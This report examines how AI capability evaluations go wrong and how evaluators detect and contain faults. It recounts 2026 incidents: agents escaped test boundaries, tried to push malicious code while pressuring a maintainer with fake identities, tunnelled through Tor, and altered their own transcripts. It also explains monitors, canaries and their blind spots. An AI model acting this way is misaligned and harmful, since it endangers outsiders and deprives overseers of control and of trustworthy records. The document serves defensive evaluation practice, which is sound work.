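She writes that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure and outweighs it. But if the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, one harmful output in 520 prompts also favors the acceptable rate, because the elevated rate predicts about five. Neither result outweighs the other, since both support the same conclusion. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate twice the acceptable one, a single failure favors the elevated rate but is weaker evidence than a clean result only if the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

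Kaur also claims that a clean result is almost no evidence of whether a model can produce a harmful output, however large the test, but this is true only if a capable model would rarely produce it. If a capable model would succeed in 10% of runs, the probability of it failing 50 times in a row is only 0.5%, so 50 straight failures are strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The most important limitation for evaluators is that the calculation assumes the test worked. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault prevented every run from recording harmful output, perhaps because somebody left a classifier on. With 520 prompts, the probability of a clean result rises to 5.5% at the elevated rate of 1% and to 12% at the acceptable rate of 0.5%. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.07 to 0.46. After a clean result, the probability of the elevated rate is 31% instead of 7%, and the probability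 that the test was broken is 57%.

More prompts make this worse. Even a model with the acceptable rate should produce about ten harmful outputs in 2,100 prompts. If the only other possible rate is the higher one, finding no harmful outputs almost certainly means that the test failed. If lower rates are also possible, the model could instead be much safer, and the number of prompts can't show which explanation is correct.

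Kaur's paper contains a remedy, although she proposes it for another purpose. She wants evaluators to run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, and to report how often it succeeds. If it succeeds at the expected rate, a fault that blocks every run is much less likely. She found that almost no developers report this rate.

An expert who tries 100 prompts against a safeguard, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100. Putting n = 100 into the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 3% on the attack success rate, but a single failed campaign supports almost no bound.

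### From one score to other results

A reader who learns that some tasks were faulty can recalculate a score only if the system card gives the underlying counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports problems with 4 of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

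If a model's card reports only that the model was below a capability threshold, readers can't tell whether the margin was one point or forty. The developer may later argue that a new model needs no extra safeguards because it is hardly more capable than the old one. If the old model was wrongly scored as failing a task, that error then supports both releases, and nobody who checks only the new model's test will find it.

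Errors can also distort a trend. Until March 2026, METR (2026) calculated its time horizons with an extra term that made all the fitted curves slightly too flat. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Correcting the error cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

In an invented example, the best horizon grows from 1 hour to 10 hours in a year, so the trend is a doubling every 3.6 months. If the correct final value is 8 hours, the doubling time is 4 months. An error that raised every horizon by the same percentage would not change the doubling time.

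METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so a 20% error falls well inside them. But the error shifted the recent models' estimates in the same direction, which also shifted the trend line through them. A handful of tasks can matter more than this error did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks and about 7 hours without the public ones. The gap came mostly from its high scores on a few long research tasks, which METR thought were probably legitimate. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

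A fault in an evaluator's shared equipment can affect several clients' results, as may have happened at Irregular. Suppose four developers' models each fail a dangerous task, and each test has a 5% chance of being broken. The chance that all four tests are broken is about 6 in a million if they break independently, but 5% if they run on the same equipment and break together. In the second case, four reassuring reports may give a government little more evidence than one.

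### When an error is material

An error is material if it could change a conclusion or decision based on the result. The evaluator can't judge this from the error's size alone. They have to work out the range of results the error leaves possible, then check whether the conclusion holds throughout that range.

In the 50-task example, the five faulty tasks are material to some claims but not to others. The ranges below assume that nobody knows how either model would have done on those five tasks.

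| Claim | Possible values | Does the error matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solves more than half of the suite | 54% to 64% | No |
| Model A reaches the 60% threshold | 54% to 64% | Yes, until the rerun |
| Model A scores higher than Model B | A leads by 8 to 28 points | No |
| Model A leads by at least 15 points | A leads by 8 to 28 points | Yes, until the rerun |
| Model A cannot evade detection, which only the five faulty tasks test | No valid evidence | Yes |

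The last row is easy to overlook. Five tasks are a tenth of the suite, but they may be all the evidence about one dangerous skill. An evaluator who checks only the overall score could call the error minor and leave an unsupported claim in the report.

The ranges can be much wider in practice. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, so the full-suite score could fall anywhere in a 30-point range. Sometimes the range comes from a disputed rule instead of faulty tasks, as with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several small errors can be material together even when none is material alone, so an evaluator should combine their effects before checking the threshold.

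### False reassurance and false alarm

When an error makes it unclear whether a model is above or below the threshold, the evaluator and developer have to choose which to assume until they know. If they wrongly assume it is below, the developer could release a dangerous model with weak protections, and strangers may suffer the attacks. If they wrongly assume it is above, they may delay a useful product or keep a tool from people who defend networks. The developer can usually reverse a delay but often can't reverse a release, especially if anyone could download the model's weights.

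Kaur turns this difference into a rule. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. With L at 100, the probability has to be below about 1%. Starting from even odds, a clean result would need 915 prompts to justify a release if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. By this rule, Model A should have the extra safeguards until the rerun, because the chance that it reaches 60% is probably far above 1%. The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of L, though, and a developer that would be harmed by a delay but not by an attack has a reason to choose a low estimate.

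Always assuming the worst would also be a mistake, since almost any large suite has a few faulty tasks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) discusses how much testing regulators can justifiably demand under EU law. It suggests starting with cheap, simple tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. Several co-authors work at the European AI Office, and another is Irregular's Dan Lahav, who declares his stake in the company. Evaluators stand to gain from more testing, but the advice suits the 50-task example, where five new runs would settle whether Model A reaches the threshold.

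When an evaluation starts with a simplified task, a clear failure may be enough to rule out an elevated risk, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when shown the vulnerable code is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. If that failure is false, testing may stop there, and no harder test will expose the mistake. A false success leads to more testing, which will probably correct it. An evaluator with limited time should therefore check the failures in a screening test more carefully than the successes.

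Developers, however, tend to have more incentive to investigate false alarms than false reassurance. A false alarm threatens a release, so the developer has a strong reason to look for the error that caused it. False reassurance lets the release go ahead, and there may be no reason to reopen the test unless somebody later misuses the model.

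## Checks before and during a test

Developers have less reason to question a reassuring result than an alarming one, so evaluators should look for errors before anybody has seen a score. Many of the checks are short scripts that finish in minutes. The evidence for most of the checks comes from particular incidents, because evaluators have published little about how often each one finds a fault.

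### Before the test

The evaluator and the developer should start by signing one written description of the test, because later checks compare the environment, the prompt and the model with it. In August 2026, OpenAI said its planned review of its work with outside testers would include scope, requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. Each entry in the description should be specific enough for an engineer to check, such as "The model may download files from these two addresses and may not create accounts anywhere" rather than "limited internet access".

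A signed description would expose a misunderstanding like the one Anthropic reported with Irregular, but not a wrong assumption that both companies share. An engineer can also still build something that doesn't match the description. The model isn't given the description, so somebody has to compare the prompt with it line by line.

When inventing a fictional company, the evaluator should check its names against real ones. Irregular did this and missed an obscure domain. A search engine can miss such a site, but looking up the domain directly will find it if the evaluator tries all the common endings. The evaluator should also check the names of software packages, user accounts and email addresses, and can register any that are free so that the model cannot claim them. Claude Mythos 5 was able to publish its malicious package because nobody had taken the name. For domains, the evaluator can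 use endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, though a model may take such an ending as a sign that it is in a test. Checking names does not help when a model finds real systems without a matching name, as Anthropic's research model did.

Once the environment is running, the evaluator should test every network path from inside it, using the machine and permissions the model will have, because a configuration file shows only what an engineer intended. The test should try web pages, direct connections to IP addresses, DNS lookups and the machines that belong to other runs. It should cover both IPv4 and IPv6, since an engineer may block one and forget the other. It should also confirm that the model can reach its target.

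Spot checks are a poor substitute for testing every machine. If 10 of 200 machines have an open connection and the evaluator tests 10 at random, it has a 59% chance of missing all the faulty ones. A script can test each machine at launch and block the run if the result differs from the signed description. This misses a connection that opens later, for example because the model changes a network setting, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in January. It also can't detect a dangerous connection that matches the description.

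The next check is to run a reference solution, a script that solves the task by the intended route, in the finished environment. This reveals an offline target, software whose flaw has already been fixed, or a grader that rejects the correct flag. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* introduces a free software package for building security evaluations and lists verifying solvability among the practices the package promotes. The package makes it easy to produce variants of an evaluation with different prompts or tools. Each variant needs its own check, because a change of tools can make a solvable task impossible.

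A reference solution can pass even when the grader rejects other correct solutions, as SWE-bench Verified showed, or when the task has an unintended easier route. It will also pass if the prompt sends the model to the wrong place or forbids a necessary step, because it doesn't use the prompt. To catch such prompt errors, the evaluator can ask a security expert who has never seen the task to attempt it with only the prompt and the model's tools. This may take days, so it makes sense to do it once per task and again after any major change to the prompt.

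The evaluator should also run an agent that does nothing. Any task it passes has a faulty grader, as happened in τ-bench. A second simple agent can print the contents of every file the model is allowed to read, without attacking anything. If it passes a task, the flag was left in one of those files. Neither agent will find a shortcut that takes skill.

A safeguard test needs a similar check on its grader. The evaluator can give the grader replies that experts have judged harmless and count any it marks as harmful as errors. *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends validating automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The guide excludes tests of safeguards and agents from its scope, but this advice applies to them too.

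Last, with the model connected, the evaluator confirms its version and safeguard configuration. The developer should supply an exact version identifier, and the evaluator should record it for every run. To check the safeguards, the evaluator can send a few requests that the misuse classifier is known to block. If they get through when the classifier should be on, or are blocked when it should be off, the configuration is wrong. The evaluator should repeat the requests after the last run, in case the developer has changed the configuration. These requests won't distinguish two similar snapshots of a model, so the evaluator depends on the developer to identify the right one.

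### During the test

An alarm on any outside connection is enough for a sealed environment, but a test that allows some outside access needs an allowlist, which permits only named destinations, and a gateway, a machine that all outside traffic must pass through and that logs it. An alarm can then go off at the first blocked request.

An allowlist doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted site. For example, a model may need access to GitHub, where programmers share code, to download a tool. It can then also use GitHub to send code or messages to strangers, unless the gateway blocks uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it to distinguish uploads from downloads.

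Transcripts contain evidence that network records lack, such as whether the model found the flag by a shortcut, refused part of the task or struggled with a broken tool. The evaluator should store them where the model can't reach them, because OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts in July. Monitoring transcripts during the test is harder because false alarms can far outnumber real break-ins. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of runs and one run in 10,000 involves a real break-in, staff will read about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and under time pressure they may start to ignore the alarms.

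Evaluators can also plant canaries just outside the boundary. A canary is a fake password, file or web address that sends an alert when used. No legitimate run should need to touch it, so false alarms should be rare. A canary can reveal a breach that the other monitors missed, but a model may leave by a route that has no canary, or recognise one and avoid it.

Before the first run, the evaluator has to decide who can stop a run and when they must. A connection outside the scope, an alert from a canary or the loss of a monitor should stop the run automatically. A person should look at less clear signs, such as a model repeatedly trying to give up, as Claude Opus 4.6 did before its break-in. Since runs can last more than a day, somebody with the authority to stop them has to be on duty at night. The evaluator should also test the stop command on a live run, because the one Claude Opus 4.6 tried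 to use did not work.

Stopped runs can distort the results whether the analyst counts them as failures or discards them, as with the cheating runs in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The report should therefore give the number of stopped runs separately.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The models had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse classifiers and left the internet open so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would.

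OpenAI reported that the prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not. The prompt did not explain how the models could use the internet. AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

In 10 of the 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

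The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Giving each run a fresh machine, a common way to keep runs separate, would not have helped because the agents had left the material on GitHub.

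The test itself also had an error. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the incident, but some agents broke the rules even with the correct instructions. The faulty prompt may also have affected the comparison of the two ranges, because if it was more common on one of them, that range would look harder than it is.

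On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation while it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. If the agents had used only ordinary connections, they might have continued for longer.

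The agents used a connection that AISI had given them. They did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as a way to limit a model's access to outside systems. On 7 July, AISI had published an exercise in which its engineers used AI models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search would not have prevented the incident, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. A check can therefore be much more useful in one test than in another, as a comparison with Irregular's error shows. The judgments below are inferences from the published accounts.

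| Check | Irregular's open connection | AISI's July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Network test from inside | Would probably have found it, if the written description called for a sealed network | Would have found nothing wrong |
| Check of fictional names | Missed the obscure domain | Little use, since the agents sought out real services |
| Reference solution | Would have found targets that were offline from the start | Would have missed the misleading prompt |
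| Signed rules for internet use | Would have exposed a misunderstanding between the companies | Would have exposed the missing instructions |
| Alarm on traffic outside the scope | Could have gone off at the first outside connection | Needed an allowlist to separate tool downloads from misuse |

### What the institute changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessing how it designed evaluations and their environments. In August, it said the redesign would include extra checks that each task was correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security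 Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation activity.

AISI called the work a first phase, and "most" implies that some evaluations were still on hold. In August it had also announced an audit of its past evaluations and an independent review by METR, whose scope the two organisations were still working out. Neither was among the three changes it reported as complete.

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department would develop "robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. This suggests that the government did not consider the existing procedures sufficient. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan also confirmed AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But it also reports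 that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, so testing may have resumed as much because access changed as because of the new security.

### American and Australian guidance

On 16 October, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Practices 8 to 10 concern reporting. The first seven, as set out in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) and summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), are:

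1. **Technical controls.** Give agents only the access they need, limit their communication with one another, and route network traffic through an allowlist and a monitored gateway. State the scope and its limits in the agents' instructions. Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.
2. **Readiness.** Define how to score the severity of an incident, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Assess the risks before starting, and start only if senior leaders are satisfied with them.
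3. **Monitoring.** Define each agent's boundary, plant canaries, and watch the model, the harness, the host machine and the network.
4. **Protection of the monitors.** Keep agents away from monitors and logs. Test the monitors by attacking them, and treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.
5. **Evidence.** Keep time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter, including the actions that a control rejected. Preserve the model and its environment as far as the investigation requires. Have people verify the key facts, and use models from a different family as a cross-check.
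6. **Shutdown.** Stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Revoke any credentials the agents obtained and rebuild the environments they compromised.
7. **Recovery.** Rebuild from verified copies, confirm that every control works, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the shutdown policies should cover monitor failures and attempts to tamper with a monitor. Without such a rule, an agent that disabled its monitor could continue unobserved.

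The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open connection that a network test finds before the first run seems to qualify. Recording it would be useful because an engineer who only closes the connection may leave the same fault in other environments.

The agencies suggest replaying the recorded incident against the new controls as part of recovery. AISI could do this with its July runs. A replay is a good minimum test, but it shows only that the controls stop one known sequence of actions. A live model may look for another route if one is blocked, so the evaluator should also let models attempt the task again in an environment with no connection to real systems.

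The seven practices concern containment much more than the accuracy of scores. An evaluator could follow them closely and still run an impossible task with a faulty grader. Some of the practices help with both problems, especially the advice on evidence, since evaluators can use the same logs to explain a break-in or a doubtful score.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga raised another objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He pointed out that the monitoring practice leaves out accounts and access tokens, which an agent uses to act on other people's services. His company may benefit if organisations monitor more, but AISI's incident supports his point. The agents there created accounts and reused a token, and the services that issued them would have had records the agents could not alter.

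Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise security tests of AI. It covers tests in which models can run code or use networks and credentials, or in which the tester has reduced the models' safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and access, and giving it short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. Operators should also test their emergency shutdown and be able to isolate systems. The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which complements the American advice on clear instructions. AISI's agents should have had rules for using the internet, and a gateway should have enforced them.

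OpenAI reported in August that Irregular was developing a white paper on containment and on running security evaluations safely, and that OpenAI would take part. The paper would be most valuable if it explained which component left Irregular's connection open, so that other evaluators could look for the same fault.

### Realism and the risk to outsiders

AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Irregular has also given models access in some tests to keep those tests realistic. Realism is a serious reason to allow access in a capability test. If a model fails because it can't download a common tool, the evaluator records a false failure, and a developer may release a dangerous model because of that result.

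Some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part. In AISI's incident, a software maintainer had to judge whether a stranger's code was malicious, and agents tried to send harmful files to other people. Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. He estimates that the true number is over 80 and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. These figures are his own and include incidents outside third-party tests.

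The risk varies widely between tests. Anthropic found break-ins in fewer than 0.01% of the runs it searched, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8%. The two organisations counted different things and used different tasks and models, so neither rate predicts the result of the next test. A good record with older models is also weak evidence about newer ones. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier generations, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

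Open internet access can make a test more realistic, but it can also make the results less accurate, because models may look up solutions or use material that other runs have left online.

Much of the benefit doesn't require open access. An evaluator can keep copies of common tools and manuals inside the test environment and let the gateway fetch others from a short list of sites. A model may still fail because it needed something not on the list. The evaluator can check the log of blocked requests for this, add the missing tool and repeat the run.

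Some abilities are harder to test this way because they involve outside services and people, but evaluators can simulate both. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target trusts, as Mythos 5 tried to do in July. Simulation let AISI study this behaviour without exposing a real project to it. However, a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently than it would on the real internet.

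Evaluators who want wider access should therefore have to show what it adds. They could start by running the same harmless tasks with a short allowlist and with a longer one. If the scores are the same, the extra access adds risk without improving the measurement. If the scores differ, the evaluator should be able to find in the transcripts which resource made the difference, and can often provide it alone. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

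## Finding the affected runs and deciding which results stand

Some faults are found only after the evaluator has delivered the scores. The evaluator then has to work out which runs used the faulty component and whether the results still support the claims based on them. How hard this is depends mostly on what the evaluator recorded during the runs.

### Stopping the tests and dating the fault

The evaluator should first stop every test that uses the suspect component, including tests for other clients. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, when it had found only transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. It identified the break-ins a day later. Stopping on a suspicion delays testing, but the evaluator can restart any test that turns out not to use the component.

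Staff should then copy the evidence before they repair anything, because an engineer who corrects a setting without saving the old version may later be unable to show which runs had it. Lahav said that Irregular fixed its open connection on the same day, and the people at risk would want that speed. Disconnecting the machines from the network stops the harm and leaves their contents intact. Staff also need to suspend automatic deletion, because many companies keep network logs for only a few weeks or months.

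To work out when the fault began, the evaluator looks for the last time anyone confirmed that the component worked and the first sign that it didn't. Every run between those two dates counts as affected until evidence shows otherwise.

The date a fault began can depend on its cause. After a fictional company in a test turned out to share its name with a real domain, Irregular blamed human oversight, said that the domain was obscure, and warned that somebody can register a matching domain after the evaluator has designed the test. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that only one of these can be the actual cause and that Irregular did not say which. If the domain already existed, every run of the scenario had the fault, but if somebody registered it later, only the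 runs after that date did. Public records would normally show when the domain was registered.

The next step is to list every run that used the faulty component. If the fault is described too narrowly, the list will miss affected runs. Irregular described the incidents as one issue from a single scenario. A list of that scenario's runs would leave out Mythos 5 and the research model, which got online in other scenarios, while a list of every machine with the open connection would include them. Irregular has published neither list, and The Record noted that Irregular's August account gave no total even for the incidents, only words such as "several" and "a handful".

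### Anthropic's review

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin looking, two days later, for signs that its own models had got out of environments that should have been sealed. It selected 141,006 runs of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, and it published them on 30 July.

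The earliest of the three dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, so they had no reason to look for break-ins. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic had also begun a company-wide security drive in April, but it later admitted that the drive had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

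Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of them. With a 10% sample, the chance would still have been below half. Anthropic did not give the size of its samples.

The July review was fast because it used AI agents to search the material. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missing set included the January run with Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem had started at least three months earlier than Anthropic had thought.

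More careful reading in July would not have caught the January run, because it wasn't in the material under review. Anthropic found the run only because it had to give a full set of transcripts to someone else. An evaluator can check for missing runs deliberately by having two people list the runs separately, for instance one from billing records and the other from server logs, and then comparing the lists.

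Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that no other large group of severe break-ins exists. It is weaker evidence about minor ones, which Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out.

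BTW Media warns against dividing three incidents by the 141,006 runs to get a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. The search also missed some transcripts, so 141,006 is not a full count of the runs with possible access.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. By 31 August, both were running again under new conditions. For example, partners must now verify the network configuration before every evaluation and first let the model under test try to escape the environment under close supervision. A monitor must be able to end a run that goes out of scope.

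During the pause, Anthropic also checked transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden resources, but it did find that models had used various misconfigurations. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere. A model that exploits a misconfiguration may still get a score it would not have earned otherwise, and Anthropic did not say which tests were involved or whether any scores had changed. In the searches it published, Anthropic looked for harm to outsiders. Finding doubtful scores requires a different search, for targets the model could not reach and answers it looked up.

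METR (2026) has also looked back at its own evaluations. At the end of August, it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update.

### How many affected runs a search misses

A finding of "no evidence" means little unless readers know what share of affected runs the search catches. Suppose the records don't show which runs had a fault, so the evaluator searches the transcripts for signs of it. If the search catches 75% of affected runs and finds six, the best estimate is eight affected runs in total, so it has probably missed about two. Because of chance, the real number missed could be anywhere from none to five. If the search catches only half of affected runs, the best estimate is that it missed six.

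Anthropic does not appear to have published a miss rate for either of its searches. The July search found three of the four incidents now known, and six of the seven runs. The true shares could be lower, because the count leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The wider search found all four incidents, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider search, which makes them an easy test.

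An evaluator can measure a search's miss rate by planting transcripts with a known fault among the real ones. If the search finds 30 of 40 planted cases, its catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. If it also finds six real cases, it has probably missed between one and four others, though this range doesn't account for chance in which real cases it found. The planted cases have to resemble the real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

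Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag is simpler, but it works badly for rare events. If a sample of 1,000 contains no break-ins, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or more than 400 runs in a set of 141,000. Sampling works much better for common problems, such as a target that was offline in a tenth of the runs.

Whether the reviewer sees the model's reasoning also affects what gets flagged. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic included the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic left it out. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. An evaluator should therefore search the transcripts twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

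### What a run record must contain

Evaluators can avoid much of this searching if they have a run record, which lists the model, harness, environment, network policy and safeguard configuration used in a run. In October 2026, a commentary in the security publication SC Media proposed that clients should be able to ask an evaluator to check their past runs against any configuration that later proves faulty. It argued that this would require every evaluation to leave a dated record with the following items. The right-hand column shows how each item is used after a fault.

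| Item in the record | What the evaluator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the environment or harness | Whether the run used the faulty build |
| Network policy actually in force | Whether the connection was open, whatever the plan said |
| List or range of targets | Whether a target matched a real system |
| Model and safeguard configuration | Whether the test used the agreed model and protections |
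| Tenancy mode (shared or separate equipment) | Whether another client's fault could have reached this run |
| Test dates | Whether the run took place while the fault existed |
| Identifier for the stored evidence | Where the transcript and logs are |

Without these items, an evaluator has to reconstruct what happened. According to SC Media, this tends to fail because the logs have expired, the team that ran the test doesn't maintain the harness, or nobody recorded which jobs picked up a changed setting.

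The list works better for containment faults than for scoring faults. To deal with a wrong answer key or a broken grader, the evaluator also needs the versions of the task and the grader, the exact prompt, the token limit, the model's final answer and the reason the run ended. Without these, the evaluator can't regrade the answer or tell whether the run crashed or the model failed the task.

Software should write the record at launch from what it finds on the machine. A person who fills it in from the plan may record "no internet access" for a machine that is online. The records are small, so an evaluator can keep them for as long as anyone relies on the results, even if it has to delete some transcripts sooner.

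A client that asks the evaluator to check its runs still has to trust the answer. It can reduce its reliance on the evaluator by getting a copy of its own records when the test ends, which need not reveal anything about other clients. If Irregular's clients all had such records, they could compare them to see whether their tests had used the same faulty path. The companies have not disclosed whether this was the case.

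### Keep, rescore, exclude, rerun or withdraw

Once the evaluator knows which runs are affected, it has to decide what to do with the results. It can ask these questions in order:

1. Does the conclusion hold whether the doubtful runs count as failures or as successes? If so, keep the result and publish the range.
2. Was only the scoring wrong? If so, rescore the stored answers.
3. Is the same model still available, and can the evaluator repair the test? If so, rerun it.
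4. Did the fault strike runs regardless of how the model was doing? If so, exclude the affected runs and report how many remain.
5. If none of these applies, withdraw the claim.

Keeping an affected result is often reasonable. In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch sent these straight to the grader, which generally marked them wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the score, 2%, and the number of errors, so a reader can work out that Grok 4 would have scored at most about 19% without them. The result therefore supports the claim that the model would solve fewer than a fifth of these problems, but not the claim that it could solve almost none.

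Rescoring takes little work because it doesn't require running the models again. The evaluator should regrade every stored answer from every model, including the ones marked correct. If it regrades only the failures, it will miss answers that were wrongly marked correct, and the scores can only go up.

Rerunning gives the best evidence when the fault changed what the model could do. Regrading can't show how Opus 4.7 would have done against a target it could reach. A rerun can be slow, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but that the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating. The developer may also have retired the version that the evaluator tested, and a newer version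 can't show what the old one would have scored.

Rerunning or excluding only the runs that visibly went wrong can bias the score. Suppose a model makes 100 runs in an environment with an open internet connection. In 80 runs it stays inside the environment and solves 48 tasks. In the other 20 it gets stuck and goes online, and in a sealed environment it would have solved only 2 of those. The correct score is 50%, but excluding the 20 runs would give 60%.

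| What the evaluator does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Excludes the 20 runs that went online | 60% |
| Reruns only those 20 from the start | 58% |
| Reruns all 100 in a sealed environment | 50% |

Excluding the 20 runs has the same drawback as discarding cheating runs. Rerunning only those 20 gives the model a second chance where it was doing badly without also retesting it where it was doing well. The evaluator should therefore choose which runs to exclude or rerun by which component they used, not by what the model did with it. If a fault cut off one machine in ten, at random, from the target, the evaluator can safely exclude every run on those machines.

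An evaluator should withdraw a claim when valid evidence no longer supports it. If the only five tasks that test evasion were impossible, the evaluator has to withdraw the claim that the model cannot evade detection, though the rest of the report may stand. This leaves open whether the model can evade detection, and the developer should treat that ability as untested.

### Fixing the rules before seeing their effect

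Evaluators often have several defensible ways to exclude runs. Suppose the threshold for extra safeguards is a score of 60%. Excluding every run from the week of the fault gives 57%, excluding the runs on one server gives 61%, and excluding the whole task gives 59%. An analyst who sees all three scores and knows that a release is waiting will probably find the arguments for 57% or 59% more convincing, and can do so without being dishonest.

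The analyst should write down the rule for deciding which results stand, with its reasons, before anybody calculates its effect. People have usually seen the original score by then, so they can't be completely blind, but they don't yet know whom each rule would help. Ideally, the person who writes the rule has no access to the scores. If someone later finds a mistake in the rule, the report can give the results under both the old and new rules.

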